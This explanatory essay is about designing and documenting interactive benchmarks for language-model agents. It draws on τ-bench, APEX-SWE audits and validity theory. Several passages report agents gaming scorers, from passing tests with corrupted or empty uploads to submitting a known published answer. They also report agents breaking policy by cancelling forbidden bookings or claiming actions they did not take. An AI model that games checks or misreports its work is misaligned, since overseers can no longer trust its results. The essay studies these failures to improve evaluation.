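# Interactive benchmarks for language-model agents: how to specify and document an evaluation programme

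## What an interactive benchmark is

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring them, that developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. Older benchmarks for large language models mostly pose a question and grade the answer. An interactive benchmark gives the model a job that takes several steps, such as repairing a program, booking a flight or handling a customer's complaint, and each step can change what the model has to deal with next. The score reflects the model's ability, but also which tools it had, who it talked to, when the test stopped, and what the test's builders counted as success.

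A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to do a job of this kind. That software, called the scaffold, gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results and sometimes keeps notes for later steps. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. The same model in two different scaffolds therefore makes two different agents, and there is no reason to expect them to get the same score.

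### One benchmark taken apart

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of customer-service agents built at Sierra, a company that makes such agents. It covers two businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, a set of tools for reading and changing it, and a policy in ordinary English that sets out what the agent may do for customers. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), reports that the shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and that the agent has six tools for looking things up and seven for changing them.

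A language model also plays the customer. For each task, this simulated user gets a short brief, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is and what they want. The simulated user learns what is in the database only from the agent's messages. Each task also has a hidden annotation that lists the reference actions a correct agent would take and any facts the agent must tell the customer.

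A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The harness is the software that conducts the test. It loads a fresh copy of the database, gives the agent the policy and tool descriptions, gives the simulated user the brief, and starts the conversation. At each turn, the agent either writes to the customer or calls a tool. The harness records the messages, tool calls, results and database changes in a record called the trajectory. The run ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal or the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

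Yao and colleagues print one run in full, in which a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order. An agent that exchanges the first item straight away changes the order's status, and the new status blocks the second exchange. The agent can avoid this by asking about both items before it changes the database. A reasonable-looking action can therefore leave the agent unable to finish the task, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question leaves the next question unchanged.

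Next comes the scorer, the part of the benchmark that assigns success or a grade. It applies the reference actions to a clean copy of the database and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for the facts that the customer needed to hear. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the reward is their product:

r = r(database) × r(replies)

So an agent that makes the right exchange but never mentions the price difference the customer asked about gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

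This design has several advantages. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reaches the result, so the agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes, and nobody has to judge the conversation. The agent also can't pass just by claiming success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

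The scorer misses anything that affects neither the final database nor the required phrases. For example, if the policy requires the agent to get the customer's consent before changing an order, and the agent changes it without asking, the two databases still match. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a reward of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for a good run. The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

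Other groups use different words for these parts. Anthropic calls a run a trial, a scorer a grader and a trajectory a transcript. It also uses "harness" in two senses. An evaluation harness runs the test, while an agent harness is what most people call the scaffold. "We changed the harness" could therefore describe a change to the test or to the system being tested.

Sierra has since released two more versions, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In τ²-bench, the simulated user also has tools. One of its domains is telephone support, where the agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone and has to talk the customer through it. Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a user, giving the agent every tool, and found that the success rate was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a user. This is decent evidence that interaction adds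 difficulty beyond the reasoning the tasks require.

The same experiments also show that the simulated user is an imperfect part of the test apparatus. In the shop domain, its error rate was 40 per cent and its critical error rate was 12 per cent. In telephone support, where the tools and the state of the phone constrain what the simulated user can do, the rates were 16 and 6 per cent.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents for the agent to search. Success in the bank tasks still depends on making the right updates to the database, not on how convincing the conversation sounds. Scores have risen since 2025, when GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34 per cent of the telephone-support tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page, part of a collection of recorded benchmark results, now marks that benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best agents score too close to the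 top for it to tell them apart.

### The older format and why it worked

Response-centred evaluation judges a final answer to a fixed input. In GSM8K, a typical example made up of school mathematics problems, the model reads a problem and writes a number, which the scorer compares with the answer key. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, want interactive tests to become their own discipline, but they also give good reasons why the response-centred format came to dominate.

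The question, the answer and the key contain most of the evidence anyone needs. Every model gets the same input, which makes scores comparable. Scores are also easy to interpret, since 80 per cent means eight questions in ten. Repeating a question requires only one more answer, so a small research group can test many models on thousands of questions. For classification, translation, summarisation and question answering, the test matches the task closely enough that a more elaborate set-up would mostly add expense.

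In an interactive benchmark, an agent's actions affect the inputs it receives later. Two agents that serve the simulated customer Yusuf Rossi may get the same opening message, but if one asks for an email address and the other for an order number, they work from different inputs from then on. Each repeat requires another whole conversation, with model calls on both sides and a fresh database. Repeats also matter more than in a static benchmark, because a small difference early in a run can affect the outcome. For this reason, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of its runs has only about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), if the runs are independent.

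Not every benchmark needs to be interactive. Xuan and colleagues want interactive evaluation to supplement the older, non-interactive kind only where interaction is part of the ability being tested.

### Consequential interaction

Their definition has three conditions:

- The system works in a loop with something outside itself: tools, an environment, a user or other agents.
- What it encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before.
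- That dependence matters to the evaluation.

Xuan and colleagues call this consequential interaction. They define an interactive evaluation as one that accepts such trajectories as evidence and has a procedure for turning them into judgments about the whole system. A τ-bench task plainly produces these trajectories and accepts them as evidence, so most of the disputes are about the procedure for judging the system from them.

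Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, use the term with a different emphasis, for tests of how well a model seeks information on a budget. In one of their tests the model reads a short, paradoxical story and has to work out the hidden explanation. A second model, the judge, holds the explanation and answers questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". The model has 20 rounds, and every question or guess uses one up. In the general form each action a_t has a cost c(a_t), and the model should maximise its probability of a correct final answer subject to

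Σ c(a_t) ≤ B

where B is the total budget. None of the six models that they tested solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With the full 20 rounds the best of them, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4 per cent.

*InteractBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to competitive programming, where a solver must learn about a hidden test case by sending queries to a program called an interactor, again within a fixed budget. More than one group therefore uses the term in the narrower sense.

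These puzzles meet the three conditions above, and Xuan and colleagues cite the work of Yue's group among benchmarks that score process and efficiency. But a question to the judge changes only what the model knows and how many rounds it has left, not the hidden explanation. Yusuf Rossi's agent changes the order itself, and asking more questions afterwards can't undo that. The contrast is imperfect, because Yue and colleagues also include poker and a repeated trust game, in which opponents respond to what the model does. The wider sense of "interactive" is the useful one for agents that act on databases, files and people.

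### Borderline cases

A dialogue with fixed later prompts does not count as interactive, however long it is. For example, a test might ask for a summary of a news story and then ask for the same summary in French. The second answer depends on the first, since the model is translating its own words. But the second prompt is the same for every model, so nothing the model does affects the conditions it faces.

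If a test grades only the final number, a hidden calculator call is just part of the computation, because the same answer would get the same grade if the model had done the sum unaided. This case is less obvious because the model does send something out and get something back. The classification also depends on the test's purpose, since an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model uses its tools economically would need the log of calls as evidence.

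Visible chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, is not interaction because nothing outside the model responds to it. Xuan and colleagues accept that such working can still be valuable evidence when the rules of a test expose it.

But a very short task can qualify. For example, an agent might make a single call to cancel an order and get back a notice that the refund will go to an expired card. The call has changed the order and raised a problem that would not otherwise have come up, which the agent must address in its next message to the customer. Two steps are enough if the scoring accounts for how the agent handles this problem.

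The hard case is a coding task scored only on the final patch. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a reported issue from a popular Python project. The agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the errors, edits the code and tries again, which is interaction by any ordinary standard. According to Anthropic, the scorer then runs the project's tests, and the solution passes if it fixes the failing ones without breaking the others.

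Xuan and colleagues seem inconsistent about whether that is interactive evaluation. They say that an agent benchmark can remain response-centred when the scorer judges only the final output, and they list SWE-bench under "task-driven extensions", a halfway category. Yet they also give a resolved repository issue as an example of task success, the first of their ways of scoring a trajectory. Their treatment of τ-bench is hard to reconcile with the strict rule too, because they list it as interactive although its scorer uses only the final database and some phrases from the agent's replies.

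The two benchmarks differ in whether the agent has to interact to produce the result. The issue and the code are available from the start, so a sufficiently good programmer could in principle write the patch in one go. But an agent has to talk to Yusuf Rossi to serve him, because only he can supply the request. Despite this difference, both scorers ignore most of the trajectory.

"Interactive" is probably best understood as describing a benchmark together with the claim that somebody wants to support with it. If the claim is that an agent resolves a certain share of issues, as judged by the projects' tests, the patch is the right evidence and a stored trajectory adds nothing. If somebody cites the same score to show that the agent debugs carefully, much of the relevant evidence was in the trajectory, which the scorer discarded. Xuan and colleagues give the example of two agents that receive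 the same pass/fail label because both pass the hidden tests, although one diagnoses the fault and makes a small local edit while the other makes brittle changes fitted to the tests it could see.

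## The argument for treating evaluation as design

Xuan and colleagues think cases like the two coding agents keep coming up because benchmark builders record trajectories without deciding what judgments the trajectories should support. They want builders to treat a benchmark as something made for a stated purpose, and they call for a "design science" of interactive evaluation. The term comes from an older literature on engineering and information systems, where it means more than careful planning.

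### What design science is

Herbert Simon wanted a science of man-made things to stand beside the natural sciences. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its own substance and organisation) and an outer environment (the surroundings it works in). A clock that can't withstand buffeting won't serve as a ship's chronometer but may still work on a mantelpiece. So it makes little sense to call an artefact good without saying where people will use it and what for.

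Simon also thought that designers often can't predict how an artefact will behave. His example was time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. Its designers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most early systems had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of their performance were far off, so the designers had to build systems, watch how they behaved and improve them in stages.

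Herbert Simon defines design very broadly. He counts everyone who plans how to turn an existing situation into one they prefer, in a line quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Herbert Simon* (2013). Every benchmark builder already does that, so a call for design science adds nothing unless it requires more.

In *Design Science in Information Systems Research*, Hevner, March and colleagues (2004) contrast two ways of studying computers in organisations. Behavioural science seeks truth by developing theories that explain or predict what people and organisations do, while design science seeks utility by building artefacts that solve a problem. An artefact can be a working system, a vocabulary, a model or a method. Researchers build it, evaluate it and use what they learn to improve it, usually several times. They consider applying known solutions to a familiar problem to be only routine design, because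 it adds nothing that other designers can use. One of their seven guidelines requires researchers to demonstrate rigorously that the artefact is useful and does its job.

Wieringa (2014), in *Design Science Methodology for Information Systems and Software Engineering*, describes a similar cycle. The researcher investigates a problem, designs an artefact to treat it, and then checks whether the artefact would treat it in the intended context. Wieringa (2017), in *Design Science Research Methods*, a set of lecture slides, also gives students a template for stating a design problem, which in slightly simplified form runs:

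Improve [a problem context] by [treating it with an artefact] such that [requirements] in order to [somebody's goal].

His example is treating a headache with a fast, safe medicine in order to get back to work. For an interactive benchmark, the template might read "improve an airline's choice between customer-service agents by scoring each agent in simulated conversations, such that agents with higher scores make fewer mistakes with real passengers, in order to avoid wrong refunds." The requirement that higher-scoring agents make fewer mistakes with real passengers is the useful part, because a benchmark might not meet it.

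### The argument, premise by premise

Xuan and colleagues write an evaluation as a function,

E: X → Y

where X is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgments (a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, a written diagnosis), and E is the procedure that leads from one to the other. Their argument then has four premises:

- When an agent interacts, it produces evidence that its final answer doesn't contain.
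- Somebody has to choose which of that evidence counts and how to turn it into a judgment.
- Different choices support different claims about the agent.
- If builders leave their choices unstated, readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

They conclude that builders should specify the evidence, the procedure and the claim together, as a design.

The premise about evidence is partly a matter of logic. If a scorer uses only the final outcome of a trajectory, it must give the same score to any two trajectories with the same outcome, whatever else happened in them. For example, the τ-bench agent that skips the customer's consent gets the same score as one that obtains consent and reaches the same outcome. Whether the lost information matters is an empirical question. Xuan and colleagues say that poor processes often predict brittle performance in deployment. That is plausible, but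 they cite nothing for it, and if it were false, the extra evidence in the trajectory would be of little use.

Every test requires someone to make choices. Somebody chose the problems in GSM8K and wrote the answer key. An interactive test requires more choices, and the right ones are less obvious. Almost everyone agrees on the right answer to a sum, but there is no such agreement on whether an agent that needed four attempts to issue a refund did as well as one that needed a single attempt.

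The best evidence that different design choices support different claims comes from *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), which examines a task from the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE. The agent has to write a script that uploads a local file of users to a dated location in cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues ran the official solution and three altered scripts through these tests. One altered script uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled all the email addresses. All four scripts passed every test. They then added a check that compares the uploaded rows with the original file, and only the official solution passed. The task was unchanged, but a pass now supports the claim that the script transferred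 the right records, rather than only that it put a file in the right place.

Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 12 tasks the tests check everything in the output that depends on the source data, in 10 they check some of it, and in 3 they check none. So in 13 of the 25, an agent could alter the data and still pass. In one of these, a script passes all 14 tests by uploading a file containing only column headings and reporting that it archived zero tickets, without ever contacting the ticketing system. Hua and colleagues confirmed the problem in two tasks by running scripts and inferred it in the rest from the test code. They wrote the bad scripts themselves, so the audit shows what faulty work the tests accept but not how often real agents pass that way.

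*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) shows how accounting rules can make agents' costs hard to compare. It uses records from the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many agents through many benchmarks with a standard harness. The leaderboard listed the cost of one 50-task evaluation as $489.29, which was 11.7 times the recalculated cost of $41.76. The figures differed because of how they accounted for prompt caching, in which model providers charge less for text that the model has already processed. Anyone choosing an agent by cost could have rejected this one because of an accounting rule they couldn't see.

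But stating the choices doesn't make scores comparable. If one benchmark allows an agent 30 actions and another allows 300, readers can learn from even perfect documentation only that they shouldn't compare the scores. To make scores comparable, builders have to make some of the same choices, and Xuan and colleagues are wary of standardizing too many of them. They want common standards for specifying and reporting claims, with plenty of variety in environments and protocols.

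The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. The premises establish that builders should state their choices, and releasing the harness and tests would do that in a loose sense, since the code contains all the choices. To conclude that evaluation should be treated as design, Xuan and colleagues need to claim that builders should first decide what they want to say about agents and then pick the tasks, protocol and scorer that could support it. They think that most builders now measure whatever their environment makes easy to measure, and they support this with a map of existing benchmarks. In the map, tests with tools mostly score success or efficiency, tests with other agents more often score safety and social behaviour, and relatively few tests of any kind score recovery from errors. This pattern fits their diagnosis, but we would also see it if builders chose their measures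 carefully and mainly wanted to know whether agents can finish the job.

### Is it only a new name?

Xuan and colleagues answer six objections to their position. Some concern particular choices, such as whether process measures are subjective or reward appearances, or whether a test fails to separate a model's performance from its scaffold's. Others, if correct, would undermine the whole approach. The simplest is that researchers already do all this under other names. For example, live benchmarks replace questions regularly so that models can't have memorised the answers, executable benchmarks run the code a model writes, and holistic suites cover many abilities at once.

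Live updates, program execution and broad coverage solve different problems, and none of them makes a benchmark interactive in the sense that Xuan and colleagues define. A live benchmark deals with leaked answers, but it can still use fixed questions and grade final responses. Running a program makes a result easier to verify, although scoring may depend only on the submitted program. A broad suite may contain no interaction.

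This argument works well against live and holistic benchmarks, but less well against executable ones, because Xuan and colleagues are themselves uncertain where SWE-bench belongs. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that interactive evaluation is a distinct category, not that the category needs its own science.

### What agent evaluation costs

Another objection is that interactive evaluation costs too much, and that making it the default would leave the field to rich laboratories. Published costs partly support this objection. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a later and larger set of records from the same leaderboard and reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 passes, where a pass is one agent going through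 one benchmark. The median pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $163. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 on its high setting, a 400-fold difference due to model prices and scaffold design.

*EarlyEval* (2026) takes its costs from a different leaderboard, where a single pass through SWE-bench Verified cost several hundred dollars. SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $1,000 for two of the three frontier models listed and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

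All these figures will become outdated as providers change their prices. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, computes every agent's cost from a frozen price list, so that later price cuts don't make newer entries look cheaper. However, a frozen list can't correct a mistake in counting cached text.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* notes that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly records a single attempt per task, which gives no measure of how much an agent's results vary between attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. At the same prices, five attempts at every task would have raised the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $200,000.

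The worry about rich laboratories is serious. A university group can probably find $163, or even $2,200, for one pass, but it will struggle to pay for dozens of passes while it develops an agent, or for a leaderboard that keeps up with new models. Speed also depends on equipment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that running a single benchmark's tasks one after another could take weeks, and that its builders cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines.

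Xuan and colleagues accept much of this, and they don't want every benchmark to be interactive. They point out that many benchmarks already produce logs, edited files and test results that the scorer doesn't use. Scoring this material would provide more evidence from runs already paid for. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, for example, analysed costs and accuracy using 58,197 records that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard already held.

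The reply overstates its case if it suggests that the extra evidence is free. Evaluators have to pay experts to read the trajectories, or pay for a model judge and then check its work. Xuan and colleagues themselves complain that builders make too little use of human validation, and more of it would add to the expense. Some savings are also available only when the evaluation makes a narrow claim. The method in *EarlyEval* predicts a run's outcome from its first part and stops the run when the prediction is confident enough. This saves many steps while leaving success rates and rankings largely intact, so it suits an evaluator who only wants to know which agents succeed. But a run that was stopped early can't show whether the agent would have noticed and corrected its mistake, so an evaluator who wants to study recovery would have to give up much of the saving.

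### When the final answer is enough

The remaining objection is that final answers are sufficient for most purposes. They have supported clear leaderboards and fast progress for years, and the benefits of a more complicated replacement are uncertain. Xuan and colleagues do not want to replace final answers, but they argue that a final answer is not enough when an agent gets the right result by corrupting stored data, ignoring the user's constraints or manipulating the person it is dealing with.

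The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because builders can often ask for a fuller final result and check it more thoroughly. For example, the fault that Hua and colleagues found in the file-upload task could be fixed without checking the trajectory. The wrong records were in the uploaded file, and one more check on that file caught them.

Another of their cases is OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins. One task is to compare defence spending in 1940 and 1953, adjusted for inflation. The benchmark is meant to test reasoning grounded in the documents, but the scorer checks only the final number, so an agent that remembered the figure from training would get the same mark as one that found it in the bulletins. Hua and colleagues suggest that the final answer should also include the source tables and the extracted values.

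Some behaviour leaves no mark on the final result. An agent might show one customer's address to another, ask for consent only after changing the order, or break something and then repair it. Evaluators need the trajectory to make claims about such behaviour. It is hard to say how much of the field's work depends on these claims, since neither the objection nor the reply gives a count. Hua and colleagues also accept that a simple test can support rankings if it has already been shown to predict performance in the setting that matters. It would therefore be useful to check whether success rates alone rank agents in the same order as a full reading of their trajectories, but Xuan and colleagues don't make this comparison.

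### What the theory of testing already covers

A more serious version of the complaint about new names is that people who study educational and psychological tests worked out most of this argument decades ago, under the name "validity". According to Hua and colleagues, Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test's scores, rather than a property of the test itself. Michael Kane later described how we get from a person's performance to a conclusion about them as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first step is scoring. For τ-bench, later steps might be inferring success on other tasks of the same kind from the score on these tasks, and then inferring success with real customers.

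Robert Mislevy and colleagues went further towards treating evaluation as design in 2003, when they set out evidence-centred design. This framework separates the task, the work product that the test-taker leaves behind, and the rules for scoring it. They define the work product by how much evidence it provides about the test-taker.

Nearly everything in the four premises has a counterpart here. Messick's definition ties a score to a claim, and Mislevy's separation of work product from scoring is close to the separation of X from E. Neither idea requires fixed questions, so both extend to trajectories without much trouble. Xuan and colleagues warn of a "construct-validity risk" when agents adapt to a particular judge or simulated user, but they do not cite Messick, Kane or Mislevy.

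Hua and colleagues draw on validity theory and studies of how people organise professional work. They ask builders to record the activity a benchmark represents, the setting, the work product the task requires, and the part of that product the scorer checks. Unlike Mislevy, they define the work product by what the next person in the workflow needs. They also give a rule for deciding when a missing check is a fault. If the task's instructions or the benchmark's claims mention a property that the scorer ignores, there is an evaluation gap. If the property comes only from an analyst's idea of how the work is done in real life, the missing check marks a scope boundary, and the score remains valid for the builders' claim.

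For example, GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from OpenAI, includes a task in which the model creates a risk-assessment tool for reviewing grants. In a real office, somebody would also have to sign the tool off and file it. Those steps are not part of the task or the benchmark's claims, so GDPval is not at fault for leaving them out, but nobody should cite the score as evidence that a model can manage the whole grant process. Xuan and colleagues have no comparable rule. They say that the evidence must match the claim but don't explain how to decide what the claim commits the builders to.

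The label "design science" probably adds two things. The first is attention to usefulness. A test can support its interpretation very well and still not be worth its cost, because a cheaper test would lead to the same decision or because nobody faces the decision it informs. The second is the expectation that the first version will have faults and that its builders will test it, change it and test it again. Both are worth having, but they supplement validity theory rather than replace it. The validity framing also has the better record so far, since it has led to an audit with a definite result.

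### What applying design science would take

Xuan and colleagues cite Simon, Hevner and Wieringa together in one sentence of their introduction and don't return to them. They don't describe a loop of building and evaluating, or test a benchmark built on their principles. Their statistical analysis compares 43 families of benchmarks in AI companies' reports with 360 academic benchmark papers. The mix of types differs (p = 0.029), with task-driven and interactive tests more prominent in the companies' reports. This is evidence about what people use, but not about whether a benchmark built from explicit principles works better.

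The paper supports the framework itself with argument and two worked scenarios, one about coding agents and the other about groups of agents that negotiate and cooperate. Hevner and colleagues class both informed argument and scenarios as descriptive methods, which they would reserve for especially innovative artefacts that may not be feasible to evaluate in other ways. The altered scripts for APEX-SWE show that other forms of evaluation are feasible here. A position paper can reasonably leave such work to others, but by the standard of the literature it cites, this one doesn't yet practise the design science of evaluation that it proposes.

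Treating evaluation as design would mean testing two artefacts, one of which is the individual benchmark. Wieringa lists what a designer should find out about any artefact: what effects it has in its context, whether these satisfy the requirements, how it compares with alternatives, and how sensitive the results are to a change of context. For the airline's benchmark, the builders could start by running agents with known faults, such as one instructed to change bookings without asking, and check whether the scorer detects them. They could then let several agents handle a limited number of real passengers under supervision and check whether those with higher scores make fewer mistakes. They should also give the same agents a cheap question-and-answer test. If it predicts the mistakes equally well, the airline has no reason to pay for the simulation. Finally, they could replace the simulated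 customer with a different model and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same, which Xuan and colleagues also recommend.

The comparison with real passengers is the hardest of these to arrange, and it may not be feasible for many benchmarks. Running faulty agents and changing the simulated customer require only the benchmark and some money. Builders should expect to find problems. The known faults in τ-bench's airline tasks suggest that benchmarks resemble Simon's time-sharing systems in this respect.

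The other artefact is the set of principles, which in Hevner's terms is a method. Testing it means finding out whether people who follow it build better benchmarks. Hua and colleagues say that the usefulness of their framework is still an open question, and they suggest comparing the design choices of benchmark developers who use the four fields with those of developers who don't. The same kind of trial could test the principles of Xuan and colleagues. Several teams could build a test for the same claim, half of them using the principles, and an outside group could then count how many planted faults each team's scorer catches. Neither paper reports such a trial. If the scorers from both groups caught about the same number, that would be a reason to think that ordinary care and a published harness are enough.

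## The parts of an evaluation programme

Building a benchmark on explicit principles requires a list of what to specify. Xuan and colleagues get theirs from the formula E: X → Y, which becomes useful once each letter has an exact meaning. Comparing their list with two rival lists shows what else a programme needs.

### Evidence, procedure and judgment

X is the admitted evidence, Y is the set of possible judgments, and E is the procedure for getting from the evidence to a judgment. In an interactive test, each item in X is a trajectory. The builders decide what to keep in it, which may include unfinished work and costs. E can combine several scorers with penalties for unsafe actions, and it includes any rule for turning repeated runs into one result.

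Writing E as a function commits the builders to ignoring evidence outside X and to giving the same evidence the same judgment every time.

A case from Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows how much depends on these choices. Im recorded 2,160 runs on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks and scored each of them in several ways. In one run, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Three scorers give three judgments:

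| Scorer | What it reads | Judgment | What the judgment is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scorer | The final database and the answer key | Fail | Whether the bookings ended up as they should |
| A model judge | The conversation | Pass | Whether the conversation looks like a request handled well |
| A simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator | Whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether the agent made one | "Premature commitment" | Whether the agent changed data when it should have refused |

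The trajectory is the same in every row, but the scorers read different parts of it, so both X and E differ. Defining X as the full record in every row, with each E using only a small part of it, would be mathematically equivalent. For documentation, though, it is better to list only what the scorer reads, because otherwise a builder can store everything, use almost nothing, and still describe the benchmark as trajectory-based.

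Some of Im's other comparisons come closer to changing one part at a time. Two people labelled 120 runs by hand and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11. The main model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, with or without the policy document. A judge that used a stronger model passed 6 without the policy and none with it. The gap between the two judges when both had the policy came from the choice of model, which is a difference in E. The stronger judge's drop from 6 passes to none came from adding the policy, which is a difference in X. Eleven runs is a small sample, and the stronger judge with the policy also failed most of the correct runs.

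The simple rule caught all 11 without calling any model. This is not very surprising, because the rule specifically detects forbidden changes. But if a task calls for a cancellation and the agent cancels the wrong booking, the rule still labels the run a "correct action". The rule also relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due, and a working airline has no such key.

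Across all the runs, the main judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it judged a run twice. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scorer on only 56.2 per cent of runs, compared with about half for a coin toss.

An agent can also reach a good outcome through a bad process. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and kept its definition of success, but discarded any success in which a model judge found a violation. A violation could be breaking the policy, misstating it, claiming to have done something that the agent had not done, inventing details, ignoring the customer's stated wishes or leaving a question unanswered. This removed between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, and changed the ranking of the models. The share of tasks that a model completed in all four of its attempts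 fell from 18–58 per cent to 2–24 per cent.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives an even higher figure for τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score (83 per cent) contained at least one procedural violation. By far the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the agent's instructions forbid but most customers would never notice. The figure is therefore good evidence that the agent often broke its instructions, but poor evidence that it often treated customers badly. Supporting the second claim would require an E that separates mistreatment of customers from other violations.

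### Is the procedure autonomous?

Xuan and colleagues call E an "autonomous program", but this seems to conflict with the rest of their account. They allow human judges inside E, count qualitative judgments among its outputs, and want builders to use more human validation. If a panel of doctors reads the transcripts in a benchmark for medical agents, the procedure is not autonomous in any ordinary sense. It isn't strictly a function either, since two doctors can read the same transcript and disagree.

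Moving the doctors' ratings into X would justify the word, because E would then be only the arithmetic that combines the ratings, which a computer can do alone. But the most disputable step of the evaluation would then count as evidence, and readers would be less likely to ask how it was done.

It seems better to drop "autonomous" and ask for a procedure that somebody else could carry out from the description. For the doctors, this means stating who they are, what they read, what instructions they follow and what happens when they disagree. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that build things such as posters, videos and software in several steps, treats human reviewers as one type of evaluator, alongside fixed rules, specialised models and language-model judges. In the survey, a signal is always a source of evidence paired with an evaluator that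 reads it. A poster page checked by both a layout rule and a human reviewer therefore produces two signals, which can go wrong in different ways.

### Two other ways to divide it up

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, divide an evaluation differently. They write a benchmark's protocol as

P = {E, I, S, V}

where E is now the environment, I is the information flow, S is the scoring function and V is the verification mechanism. Scoring assigns credit. Verification supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in a way that fits the claim about its ability.

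The separation matters because a scorer can be right and its score still misleading. One task in the AutoLab benchmark asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The best solution, with 60 comparisons, is public. An agent submitted the published network, and the scorer correctly gave it full marks. The trajectory contains no sign that the agent searched for its own solution, so the score is little evidence of whether it could discover one. A better S wouldn't help, because the answer was correct. Shao and colleagues found such shortcuts to be common in some benchmarks; in one of them, they appeared in 67 per cent of trajectories.

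Information flow is the other part that E: X → Y lacks. X covers what the evaluator sees, while I covers what the agent can see, and the sorting network went wrong because the agent had access to the answer. A builder can write this part down quite compactly. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents organise knowledge, defines a task as

T = (w, g, s₀, E₀, A, B, O)

Here w stands for fixed copies of the sources, g for the user's goal, s₀ for the initial state, E₀ for the public evidence, A for the permitted tools, B for the probe budget and O for the private answer key. The agent may have everything except O. The notation doesn't enforce this, so somebody still has to check that the agent can't reach O.

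The same benchmark also shows that a task definition is only one part of an evaluation programme. It has one protocol in which the model answers without using any tools, and another with a research phase before the answer. The same task can therefore belong to a response-centred test or an interactive one.

Wang and colleagues use more ordinary headings. Their evaluation protocol fixes four groups of choices:

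- the task set, including inputs, starting states and reference data
- the metrics, with their scoring rules and pass marks
- the run configuration, meaning model and prompt versions, tools, budgets, access to human help and stopping rules
- the analysis plan, which covers repeated trials, baselines, uncertainty and how to count failures.

The analysis plan is the valuable addition, because the same scores can support different conclusions depending on how they are analysed. Xuan and colleagues put the combining of repeated runs inside E and say little more about it there. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, has 24 base tasks but 72 runs for each agent, because it runs the tasks under several conditions and repeats some of them. Its builders state that the variants and repeats don't count as extra tasks. A reader who treated the 72 results as separate tasks would be too confident about how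 the agent would do on a new task.

The claim also affects which runs are necessary. Wang and colleagues argue that an average success rate supports only a claim about how well a system does the tasks. Evaluators must repeat the same tasks under fixed conditions to claim that the system is reliable, and change the conditions and compare the results to claim that it is robust. Careful scoring can't make up for missing comparisons, which is a reason to settle the analysis before the runs start.

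The three schemes overlap a good deal, but each leaves something out:

| What a reader needs to know | Xuan and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What situation the agent faced | Outside the formula | Environment | Task set, run configuration |
| What the agent could find out | Outside the formula | Information flow | Partly, in run configuration |
| What the scorer read | X | No separate part | Part of each signal |
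| How the evidence became a score | E | Scoring | Metrics |
| Whether the agent earned the score as intended | No separate part | Verification | No separate part |
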